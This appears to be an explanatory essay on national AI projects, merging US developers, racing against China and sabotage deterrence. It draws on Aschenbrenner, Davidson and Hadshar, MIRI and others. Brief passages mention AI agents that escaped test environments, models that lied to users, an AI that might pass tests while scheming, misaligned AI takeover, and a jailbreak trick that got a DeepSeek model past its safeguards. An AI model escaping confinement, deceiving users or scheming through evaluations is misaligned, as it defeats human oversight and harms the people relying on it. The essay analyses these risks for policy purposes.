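Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described one version in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. AI developers, cloud providers and the government might form a joint venture through defence contracts, similar to the Pentagon's work with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The developers would merge more or less voluntarily, and the government would not necessarily own them. Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site, where the state would vet them, monitor them constantly and limit their freedom to leave. Aschenbrenner expected this to be under way by 2027 or 2028.

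A merger doesn't cover companies that stay out or start-ups founded later, so it also needs a ban on private frontier training. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that the US government might achieve this with the Defense Production Act. Under the Act, the president can compel companies to accept national defence contracts and can control the distribution of scarce materials and services. If the project took most of the available computing power, nobody else could train a frontier model, even without a formal ban. Lawyers disagree about whether the president could go this far, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

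In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) say the harder question is who would run the project. They work at the consultancy Gladstone AI and interviewed more than 100 people, including special forces veterans, intelligence officers, AI company staff and constitutional lawyers. If a single department had to own the project, they would choose the Department of Energy, which has experience with supercomputers, secure infrastructure and nuclear non-proliferation. But most of the energy, defence and security specialists they asked, including some inside government, doubted that the department could run such a project well from day to day. Harris and Harris would therefore limit the government to general supervision and close monitoring of security, control of the AI and the chain of command.

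Harris and Harris also doubt that the government could pay for everything. The large cloud companies expected to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to nearly 20% of the federal discretionary budget. They suggest that private investors keep funding the work and receive the profits from any models that the project can sell securely. This would cover the cost, but a project with investors to repay would keep some of the commercial pressure that makes separate companies hurry.

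### Careless companies or China

Some of Aschenbrenner's reasons for a merger rest on the weakest-link claim. He thinks that competition could push every company to rush through the period in which AI rapidly improves AI, and that at least some companies would neglect safety. A careful company might want to use part of its lead for safety research, but it can do this safely only if its American competitors do the same. He also expects foreign spies to steal the models of badly protected companies, and everyone would then depend on the thieves' precautions. His version of step 4 of the argument is that regulation is too slow for a crisis that changes every week.

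His other reasons would apply even if all the companies were equally careful. He argues that superintelligence would be the most powerful weapon in the world and that no chief executive should command it. Pooling America's chips and researchers would also help the country stay ahead of China. He presents the merger mainly as a prediction, though. He expects the government to take charge once officials understand what the companies are building, and he would rather it did so early than in the middle of a crisis.

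Beating China is the only rationale for the best-known official proposal. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, made it the first recommendation of its 2024 report. The Commission asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (The Washington Times, 2024). The recommendation, which Hyperdimensional's *Questions Unasked and Unanswered* quotes, includes multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies and a "DX" rating, which would put the AI industry's orders ahead of most others at its suppliers.

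These measures don't require the companies to merge. If Congress gave five competing developers more money and faster chip deliveries, every domestic weak link would remain and would reach dangerous capabilities sooner. The Obsolete Newsletter, a freelance journalist's publication about AI and geopolitics, called the evidence behind the Commission's proposal "threadbare". A year later, the Commission instead put a new federal body for economic statecraft at the top of its 2025 list, according to the Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*.

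Harris and Harris also write mainly about China, but they put security before speed. They believe that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American companies, and that the United States therefore has no real lead until it secures them. On this view, a badly protected company is a weak link even if it trains its AI carefully.

### What a merger does to the total risk

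The earlier example had five careful developers, each with a 1% risk of causing a catastrophe, and one careless developer with a 20% risk, for a total risk of 23.9%. Suppose the five careful developers are American and merge. The effect on the total risk depends on whether the careless one is also American and joins them.

| | Careless developer is abroad | Careless developer joins the merger |
|---|---|---|
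| No merger | 23.9% | 23.9% |
| Merged project has a 1% risk | 20.8% | 1.0% |
| Merged project has a 5% risk | 24.0% | 5.0% |
| Merged project has a 20% risk | 36.0% | 20.0% |

If the careless developer is abroad, a merged project with a 5% risk doesn't reduce the total risk, because the five companies already had a combined risk of 4.9%. Even a perfectly safe project would leave the careless developer's 20% risk. If the careless developer joins, the merger can remove almost all the risk, provided that the project adopts the careful companies' standards.

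The companies with the lowest safety grades from the Future of Life Institute include both American and Chinese developers. An American merger would absorb Meta and xAI but leave DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba unchanged.

The table also assumes that a merger does not change how anyone else behaves. If the merger made the foreign developer hurry, and this raised the developer's risk from 20% to just over 23%, it would cancel the whole benefit of a project with a 1% risk. But the unmerged companies may be more dangerous than the example assumes. If racing against one another had doubled their risks to 2% each, the same project would cut the total risk from 27.7% to 20.8%.

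### Racing and security

Davidson and Hadshar ask how a merger would affect racing, security and the concentration of power. They call their analysis a rough research note. By "western" they mostly mean American, since they expect no other serious contenders outside China.

They think a merger would reduce racing between American companies, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside one project can still compete, and regulation could restrain companies that stay separate. Competition also has some benefits. Companies examine their rivals' systems for faults, publish safety research to look more responsible, and may build safer products if customers can tell which products are safer.

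Merging the developers could lengthen or shorten the United States' lead over China. Pooling their computing power might lengthen it, and the country could later use that lead to pause. But bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas might slow the project down, and China might speed up in response to the merger. A government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would also find it politically harder to pause, however long its lead.

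A single project would have fewer systems to defend than several companies, and more help from the intelligence agencies. However, a declared national effort would probably attract earlier and more determined attacks. It might also be much larger than the companies it replaced. In one of their replies to readers, the authors imagine three laboratories with 100 employees each becoming a project with 1,000, any of whom could be a spy. They conclude that a single project's models would be harder to steal but also more valuable to thieves. A merger would therefore add more protection against minor thieves than against China.

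Several readers thought this underrated the weakest-link problem. One supposed that a hacker has a 50% chance of stealing the model from a single project, or a 33% chance against each of three separate projects, because the hacker has to divide the effort. The chance that at least one theft succeeds is then 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%. Three projects would be as secure as one only if the chance of theft from each were below about 21%.

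One author replied that several projects do not have to be as secure as a single one, as long as each is secure enough. The author expected the US government to be able to protect between two and five projects to the second-highest level on a five-level scale, and perhaps to the highest, which is meant to withstand the best foreign intelligence services. The interviews by Harris and Harris give little support to that expectation. A former Israeli intelligence operative told them that the highest level would be "really hard" to reach. Former special forces operators who toured an AI data centre described a way to disable a $2 billion facility for at least six months on a budget of $20,000 to $30,000. If one site is this hard to protect, five would be harder, though a successful attack on one would leave the other four working.

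### Power and the verdict on merging

Merging would also remove the project's competitors, who are best able to notice misconduct and most eager to expose it. Competition forces companies to sell good models cheaply to many customers. A single project could keep its best models for itself, and everyone else would fall further behind. The project would work more closely with the government, because a president can pay more attention to one project than to six. Davidson and Hadshar think all this would make a coup easier.

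Good design could help. Davidson and Hadshar suggest, for example, that the project do only pretraining and safety testing, then supply models slightly behind the frontier to many private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. This would end the domestic race to train ever larger models and leave the project in control of less. But some weak links would return, because a careless company could adapt a capable model badly or let someone steal it. Davidson and Hadshar also worry that a powerful project could later ignore such arrangements, since they are only policy, whereas a company with competitors has to keep selling to survive.

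They think nobody can be confident whether a merger would be good or bad. Their best guess is that it would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They would rather improve how things go under either one project or several than push for one of these, since how well a project is designed matters more than how many projects there are.

They say they could change their minds if, for example, it proved impossible to secure more than one project, regulation failed to slow the domestic race, or China couldn't speed up much, perhaps because it lacked chips. They also put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10% and acknowledge that they have not modelled how to weigh this risk against the danger of concentrated power.

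That last point probably explains much of the disagreement. Suppose a merger halves the risk of an AI catastrophe, and that a political disaster would be equally bad. By the earlier formula, someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe without a merger at 10% should accept the merger only if it adds less than about 5% political risk. Someone who puts it at 50% should accept up to 33%. Two people could therefore agree about everything Davidson and Hadshar say on coups and still disagree about whether to merge.

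Davidson and Hadshar think a merger is plausible but far from certain, though its supporters sometimes argue that it will happen anyway and the only question is how well. Rising training costs favour fewer projects, but if AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, the market could support at least two. Antitrust law discourages monopolies, and the government can be heavily involved through contracts without merging developers. To keep the leading developer from getting too far ahead, Davidson and Hadshar would consider making it sell its competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. That would limit the leader's power, but it would also give less careful developers a more capable model than they could build themselves.

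### Another draw from the urn

One reader thinks Davidson and Hadshar left out the best argument for merging, and makes it by adapting Bostrom's urn of inventions. In this version, each attempt to build AGI is a draw from an urn of aligned and misaligned AIs. More projects mean more draws, and so a higher chance that somebody draws a misaligned AI. The reader thinks a misaligned AI does more harm than an aligned one does good, because killing people or seizing control is easier than preventing it. The danger therefore rises with the number of projects, even if none is racing. The reader would prefer one tightly controlled process that draws rarely, inspects each AI, and uses the aligned ones for safety research before drawing again.

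This restates the earlier formula for independent risks, so a single project helps only if it builds fewer AIs or checks each one better. Another reader did expect a single project to do this, since it could stop to investigate early signs of scheming without worrying about a domestic rival.

Davidson replied that one responsible company might reduce the risk from all of them. It could discover a reliable alignment method and share it, produce convincing experimental evidence that ordinary training leads to scheming, or show that a safe way of working is commercially viable. The first reader put the chance of meaningfully changing the risk at 75% for the alignment method, 30% for the evidence of scheming and 20% for the proof of commercial viability, but doubted that companies would hand valuable secrets to competitors.

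Davidson compared five hypothetical projects, two of which have solved alignment, with a single project that has a 40% chance of solving it, and he prefers the five. Under the strict weakest-link rule, the five are much worse, because three of their AIs are certain to be misaligned. Which option is better depends on whether the two aligned AIs can contain the other three. If each containment succeeds or fails independently, each needs a better than 74% chance of success for the five projects to beat the single project's 40%. If the aligned AIs would contain either all three or none, a chance above 40% is enough.

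Davidson thinks good apples matter more now and will for the next few years, but that this could reverse once AI can design weapons able to end the world. So the weakest-link case for a merger becomes stronger as AI improves, but by then it may be too late to organise one.

Later events slightly changed both their views. The reader pointed out that companies had released models that blatantly lied to users, and that customers, including the reader, had used them anyway because they were so capable. Davidson agreed that this weakened his hope that customers would reward safety, though he doubted that an ordinary government project would do much better. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also probably better than six. In Polborn's model of racing, by contrast, the danger is greatest with two competitors.

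The merged project's standards are also uncertain. One reader feared that the Trump administration would put someone in charge who neither understood nor cared about the dangers. If that happened, the merger would lower the standards of every laboratory in the country to those of the least careful one.

### Safety features for a merged project

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a merger less dangerous, without taking a position on whether one is likely or desirable. Her recommendations draw on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. She wants the project's leaders to keep reassessing how difficult alignment is, stay willing to abandon the race if they cannot win it safely, and plan from the start for what happens after AGI. She then proposes seven safety features.

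| Feature | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Information escalation | Technical staff report to the leadership at regular intervals, after set increases in computing power and whenever a listed dangerous capability appears |
| Pause protocols | Both staff and leaders can stop work in an emergency, and each new stage requires evidence that it is safe to continue |
| Board oversight | Technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, approve or reject new training runs and wider permissions for AI systems |
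| Audit and risk monitoring | Internal auditors check how managers handle risk, and a separate team estimates the chance of catastrophe at every checkpoint |
| Geopolitics division | Specialists track rival countries and prepare for events such as stolen models, military threats or a power grab inside the project |
| Designated verification project | Engineers develop ways to check compliance with international limits on AI, such as controls built into chips |
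| Automated research plan | The board limits what AI may do in AI research, and oversight increases as research speeds up |

For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system the American government set up in 1959 to send critical intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the delivery time to the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Hastings-Woodhouse also suggests a formal channel that would have to resolve disputes when staff disagree with a safety decision. A representative would speak for the staff so that they could stay anonymous. Harris and Harris likewise want overseers to speak directly to researchers, because the two heard repeatedly that AI companies filter what they tell the government.

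These recommendations are expert judgements about an organisation that does not exist, so nobody knows how much they would reduce the risk. In the earlier example, features that lowered the merged project's risk from 5% to 1% would let an otherwise useless merger cut the total risk from 24.0% to 20.8%. But the government could require most of these features from separate companies. Ordering five developers to report dangerous capabilities and to get a board's approval before each large training run could lower their risks without concentrating power. A merger mainly adds the ability to stop all domestic training with one decision, which would help little if the president making that decision is determined to beat China.

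### The Manhattan Project analogy

Aschenbrenner and the Commission compare their proposals to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Aschenbrenner uses the history mainly to show how suddenly a government can change course. In 1939 officials gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000 for his research, and even that took months. By December 1941 the United States had launched a full-scale effort.

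An AGI project would differ from the Manhattan Project mainly because it would take over several companies that are already working as fast as they can. Hardly anyone in the West was working on a bomb before the Manhattan Project, as one of Davidson and Hadshar's readers pointed out. The Manhattan Project is therefore not evidence that merging active competitors speeds up their work, nor is it an example of a government removing careless domestic developers.

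Companies also have less need for government funding now than in the 1940s, when the government could provide money on a scale that no company could. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* repeats Aschenbrenner's estimate that the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of American output at its peak, which would now be about $100 billion a year. That is a third of what the cloud companies expected to spend on infrastructure in 2025.

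The same reader suggested nuclear fusion as a better comparison. In the 1960s many groups tried different reactor designs and learned quickly. Funding then concentrated on one expensive design, the tokamak, and progress became very slow. Another reader replied that the necessary magnets, materials and electronics did not exist yet, so fusion probably became centralised because it was difficult. If the first reader is right, a merger might delay dangerous AI. People worried about safety would welcome that, but it would defeat a plan for beating China.

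An AI project would also be much harder to keep secret than the Manhattan Project, which Congress and even the vice president did not know about. Aschenbrenner says an AI project should not repeat that secrecy, and it probably couldn't. Everyone Harris and Harris consulted agreed that rival countries would notice the project's enormous use of electricity.

The comparison with nuclear weapons works better as an argument about who should be in charge. Aschenbrenner wants superintelligence under a similar chain of command, with elected leaders, laws and courts to restrain it. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, agrees that both technologies can give one person enormous responsibility. But she points out that the American president can order a nuclear launch alone, that some members of Congress want to restrict this power, and that polls find most Americans uncomfortable with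 it. Copying the nuclear system might only move control of superintelligence from a chief executive to a president.

Harris and Harris note that the operators of a nuclear weapon choose little more than where to aim it and whether to launch it, whereas those of a superintelligence could ask it for almost anything. Codes and keys can prevent an unauthorised launch, but an AI project would also have to check what its authorised staff ask the AI to do. Scientists could see that the first bomb worked when they tested it, but an AI might pass its tests while scheming.

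### The dispute over nationalisation in 2026

Government ownership of AI companies entered mainstream American politics in 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public own half of each large AI company, and Trump administration officials reportedly discussed taking shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither plan would merge the companies. They could keep racing each other, and the government would have a financial interest in their success.

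Adam Thierer opposes all such plans in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He distinguishes "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns the companies outright, from "soft" versions such as government shareholdings or profit-sharing, and argues that both replace competition with political decisions. He says competition among many companies shows which ideas work, while officials would have to choose in advance which companies and methods to support. He would use broad taxes and general regulation instead.

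Learning by trial and error is a good defence of markets when the errors are survivable. It fails if one company's error could kill everyone, because nobody would be left to learn from it. Thierer's preference for regulation meets this objection if regulation can bring the least careful company up to standard, so the disagreement again depends on step 4.

Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, argues in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the government should instead use the Defense Production Act to seize the AI companies without compensation. He notes that Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. The public cannot tell whether such people are building something that could cause human extinction or exaggerating the danger to attract investors, and Ackerman thinks neither possibility justifies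 leaving them in control. He also objects to a few rich men deciding the future of white-collar work.

Ackerman distrusts all the companies, not just the worst one, so his argument does not rely on the weakest-link claim. Taking over the companies would reduce the risk from the least careful one only if the government then ran them to a higher standard. Seizing them without payment might also drive away the investors Harris and Harris expect to fund the work.

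The Trump administration has so far done much less than either man discusses. On 4 October 2026, after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). The Force has no statutory authority or budget, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). Its four leaders are the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's head of research and the government's personnel director. Their job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and groups such as consumers and religious organisations. Trump described no specific actions or oversight, according to *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (The News International, 2026).

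The leaders of the Force therefore cannot pool the companies' chips, move their researchers or forbid a training run. One of the four, Andrew Ferguson, may have more influence as chairman of the trade commission, where he is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that escaped from their test environments.

The companies' own promises are also weak. Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk signed a one-page safety accord with Trump. Stan reports that the accord has no penalties or timetable. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but declined to sign.

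## Outpacing and disabling rival countries' projects

A merger does not affect foreign developers, so people who support a national project because of the weakest-link claim also need a way to deal with companies abroad. Some favour a dominance strategy, in which their country gets far enough ahead to dictate terms to the others. Most of those who favour this strategy are American, and the rival they have in mind is China.

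### From a lead to a settlement

Amadori and colleagues identify three beliefs behind the strategy. The first is that once AI can do AI research by itself, the leader's advantage will keep growing until nobody can catch up. The second is that the leader can then turn its better AI into overwhelming military power. The third is that it can use that power to neutralise its opponents with little loss or risk to itself.

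Supporters want to begin by widening their lead over rival countries. Aschenbrenner warned in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) that China could compete by building more data centres than the United States and stealing its algorithms. China had added about as much electricity capacity in the previous decade as the United States has in total, and he thought its chips were good enough, though behind the best. He expected China to match American AI unless American companies improved their security very soon.

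The plan in Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) relies more on chips. Anthropic thinks tighter export controls and action against distillation could give democracies a lead of 12 to 24 months, up from several months now. It cites a forecast that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Two Anthropic representatives had already asked Congress for stronger controls. Clark (2025) wanted the controls to cover certain model weights as well as computing power, and Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

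The leader then has to turn better AI into military superiority. Aschenbrenner compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 3,000, although the two armies were similar in size. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive, even against a nuclear power. Better sensors might find its submarines, tiny drones might sabotage its missiles, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for each missile that survived. He thinks a lead of a few months might be enough if AI progress suddenly accelerated.

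Aschenbrenner wants the United States to be able to use part of its lead for safety, for example by pausing for six months during the most rapid progress or by moving much of its computing power to alignment research. He says a lead of only two months would leave no margin for safety.

Once the United States was clearly going to win, he would have it offer China a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of AI. Such a deal is close to the military ending that Amadori and colleagues describe, because China would have little reason to accept it unless it believed that the United States could impose a deal. In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei hoped that democracies could turn superior AI into a "durable advantage" and perhaps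 an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the position they held when the Soviet Union collapsed.

Aschenbrenner uses nuclear non-proliferation as his precedent. The United States offered other countries help with civilian nuclear technology and backed the rules with its military power. But the Soviet Union, a rival superpower, already had nuclear weapons and helped negotiate the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The arrangement discouraged other countries from getting nuclear weapons but did not make the Soviet Union give up its own.

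### Whether the lead is long enough

Delaying for safety shortens the lead that a country needs to dominate its rivals. Suppose the United States is 18 months ahead of China and must stay at least a year ahead to dictate terms. It can then delay for up to six months. With a lead of 12 months, the bottom of Anthropic's range, it cannot delay at all.

If staying three months ahead were enough, a project with a 12-month lead could spend nine months on safety. But a three-month lead would be decisive only if AI were improving extremely quickly. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the strategy depends on such a sudden leap, because with gradual progress other states would keep pace or intervene. A sudden leap would also give developers the least time to find new ways of controlling their AI.

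In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that being slightly ahead would be decisive. They imagine AI progress as a series of numbered levels, where an AI at level 30 might overwhelm one at level 15 but not one at level 29. The leader would therefore need to be many levels ahead, which is difficult when followers can copy or steal its models. Rapid self-improvement could open a large gap, but the leading country would benefit only if it still controlled its AI.

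The strategy also depends heavily on Aschenbrenner's claim that superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrents, because a country that can still destroy American cities does not have to accept American terms. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. Nobody can test either claim yet.

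### Rivals who attack first

A country that expects another to dominate it has a reason to act while it still can. Katzke and Futerman describe the dilemma this creates for the United States. If China can spy on the American project, it can copy the work and keep up. If it can't spy on the project, it may decide to attack data centres or chip factories, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. In a war game they cite about a race to powerful AI, the countries that fell behind regularly started a direct military conflict.

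Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war, and in their view each has a problem. Rivals might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then the United States would have no reason to race. The United States might hide its progress, but nobody could hide such a large project. Rivals might think they could win the race themselves, but a race that both sides expect to win leaves no time for safety.

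The reply about unaware rivals does not fully answer someone who accepts the weakest-link claim. A careless foreign company could build a misaligned AI by accident even if its government had no interest in AI's military uses, so someone might want to get far ahead before that government took notice. But the government would have to remain unaware while the United States openly spent huge sums on gaining power over it.

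Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a rival would attack. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they seem unlikely to go to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. Still, the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and clear signs that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself might cause similar alarm. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a possible cause of war between the United States and China.

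### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose using this danger to restrain every country. They call the arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain it, a state that tried to build superintelligence would expect its rivals to stop the project, first by covert sabotage, then by open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing the data centres. Every state would therefore hold back. MAIM is an obstacle to dominance and also an alternative to it, since no country has to win or control the others.

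MAIM partly reverses the weakest-link problem between states, in which the least cautious state decides how much risk everyone runs. Under MAIM, any state able to sabotage the others can block a project it considers too dangerous, so the most cautious or most suspicious state decides instead. Mistakes by a suspicious state could then be disastrous. In one of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's examples, a state wrongly believes that a rival is training its most advanced AI in a particular data centre and considers firing missiles at it.

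Barnett and Scher (2025) explain in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that such a system is stable only if each state can see its rivals' progress and disrupt it before any of them secretly breaks through the accepted limit. Security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing models, but weak enough for rival governments to spy on the projects and sabotage them. The dominance strategy calls for the tightest possible security, which would undermine this arrangement. If hacking and covert sabotage became impossible, the remaining threat would be a missile strike.

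States have sabotaged one another's weapons programmes before. The United States and Israel launched cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, and the United States interfered with North Korea's. Neither target was a rival of equal strength, so these cases are weak evidence of how China or the United States would respond to sabotage.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect MAIM to slow AI progress only temporarily, because better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers do without huge data centres. They also worry that states would design their AI to outmanoeuvre foreign rivals, which might make it more inclined to seek power. Barnett and Scher add that even if the two countries stopped fearing each other, they might still rush towards superintelligence for economic reasons.

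### Using up the time for safety

Supporters of racing argue that faster progress need not harm safety, because slowing AI progress would also slow safety research. Researchers need advanced AI to study, and that AI may do much of the work of aligning its successors.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that the amount of safety work done before each new level of capability matters more than how fast that work is done. If AI development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long with each generation of AI before a more capable one replaces it. Racing also makes safety tests less useful, because discovering that the next model is dangerous helps only if the developer is free to stop. Barnett and Scher think that a racing project would solve only the easiest safety problems, because the difficult ones take time to notice as well as to fix.

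Aschenbrenner agrees that a close race would be terrible for safety, which is why he wants a long lead. The remaining disagreement is whether a government bent on winning would use any of that lead for safety. Rendall and colleagues quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's fear that officials might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind. A fixed commitment to pause at a certain point would help, but a president who thought the lead was shrinking could abandon it.

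### Catastrophes that alignment does not prevent

Even if the winner's AI does what its operators want, several dangers remain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways in which AI could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm:

- misaligned AI takes over
- someone uses aligned AI to dominate the world for malevolent ends
- a state starts a war to stop a rival from getting AGI
- repeated disruptions weaken society until it collapses
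- people and institutions gradually hand power to AI systems, each of which behaves as intended

Alignment directly removes only the first of the five dangers. If each had an independent 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be 22.6%, and solving alignment would reduce it only to 18.5%. These percentages are invented, and the dangers may affect one another. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept, for example, that people may be more likely to misuse AI if they can control it reliably.

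All five dangers could exist without a race, so they are reasons against racing only if speed makes them worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that it does, because several of the remedies are political. Legislatures need time to debate laws, and rival governments need time to negotiate, even if better AI helps people deliberate.

### Whether China is racing

In an October 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues warn that the United States could lose the race, that the race could start a war, and that humanity could lose control of the winner's AI. The paper is not independent support for the conclusions of *Against racing to AGI*, because two of the three researchers wrote both. It does answer Aschenbrenner more directly. The researchers say his plan assumes that China will not attack first, that it will then submit or the United States can disarm it at an acceptable cost, and that the American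 government will want a safety regime. They see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence is aligned.

Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing now. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that characterised the nuclear arms race, and China does not obviously talk or act in public as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. The United States has also been inconsistent, since it has let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They fear that American talk of a race could provoke a real one.

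Anthropic disagrees, noting that China has spent tens of billions of dollars on AI and chips and that both governments describe themselves as competitors. China may want better factories and weapons rather than superintelligence, but public evidence cannot rule out a secret project. A Chinese company can also be careless even if its government isn't trying to dominate anyone, so Rendall and colleagues' evidence weakens the case for beating China more than it weakens the case for doing something about Chinese developers.

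Whether it makes sense to race when a rival might hold back depends partly on how good winning alone would be. The table shows one country's payoff under three sets of assumptions. In the first row, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe their opponents' view, and in the second, their own. The third row comes from Katzke and Futerman.

| | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
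|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing is riskier and wins less | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning alone is also dangerous | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, racing is better whatever the rival does, so the situation is a prisoner's dilemma. In the third row, it is a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back if the other will. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will do the same.

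The second row alone does not support restraint, because racing is just as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case depends on their claim that racing makes the rival more likely to race. If American racing made China certain to race, the United States would do better to hold back as long as the chance that China would race even without American racing was below two thirds. They intend only the order of the payoffs to matter, so this threshold is just an illustration. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

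### MIRI's four scenarios

Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI, compare a national project with three other ways governments might respond to advanced AI. In the "Off Switch and Halt" scenario, countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere and eventually use them. "Light-Touch" resembles the present, with private companies in charge and little regulation. "Threat of Sabotage" is their version of MAIM. They rate four risks in each scenario.

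| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime or values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are judgements by two people who already favour a halt. They rate a national project as better than the present situation only in making misuse less likely, and as worse on the risks of war and of a lasting bad regime.

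Their national project needs seven things to go right. The United States must keep its lead, stop dangerous capabilities from spreading to terrorists, and avoid war and sabotage. Hardware and existing methods must not hit a limit before the AI is powerful enough. The AI must be aligned and must give the United States a decisive strategic advantage. Finally, the government must use that advantage firmly enough to secure the world without becoming a tyranny.

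If each of these had a 90% chance of going right, independently of the others, the project would succeed only 48% of the time. At 95% each, it would succeed 70% of the time. If failures tended to happen together, complete success would be more likely than this. Some failures would also do little harm, since a project that ran into a technical limit might only waste a lot of money.

If a government goes ahead anyway, Barnett and Scher suggest it aim for one specific strategic capability instead of superintelligence, because a weaker AI should be easier to control. This resembles MIRI's 2017 plan for a minimal AGI. They also want the project to be able to recognise when it has become too dangerous and switch to organising a halt.

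### If restraint hands the lead to someone less careful

The supporters' best answer is that if the United States holds back, someone less careful may build superintelligence instead. Anthropic makes a similar argument against pausing alone. It also reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In an American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

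These figures, like the Future of Life Institute's grades, are better evidence about precautions against misuse than about which developers would lose control of a superintelligence. Anthropic also competes with the Chinese companies it describes, but that doesn't make the figures wrong.

Aschenbrenner adds that a treaty would not hold in a close race. He thinks a government that took the danger seriously would also understand how much it could gain by breaking the treaty, and that breaking it would be too easy. How well inspectors could detect cheating with technical verification is therefore central to the dispute.

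Katzke and Futerman oppose racing, but they give an example in which a rational government would race. In it, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. If it does not build superintelligence, there is a 20% chance that China will, which the United States considers equally bad. Racing therefore reduces the risk of disaster from 20% to 10%.

Small changes reverse this result. Holding back is safer if racing also has more than an 11% chance of causing an equally disastrous war, or if American restraint would cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence from 20% to below 10%. The example also assumes that an American superintelligence would remove the danger from China. If China still had a 20% chance of causing a disaster afterwards, racing would raise the total risk to 28%.

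Export controls and better protection of model weights make sense on either view. They slow careless developers whether or not the leader races, and Barnett and Scher point out that they would also make a halt easier to enforce. Katzke and Futerman say that the United States can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. But export controls could provoke a race if China sees them as preparation for dominating it.

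The case for dominance would be stronger if export controls widened the American lead to more than a year, and if an extra six months of safety work solved problems that researchers could not solve during a race. It would be weaker if rival countries kept pace by copying, or if nuclear forces proved easy to protect from much better AI.

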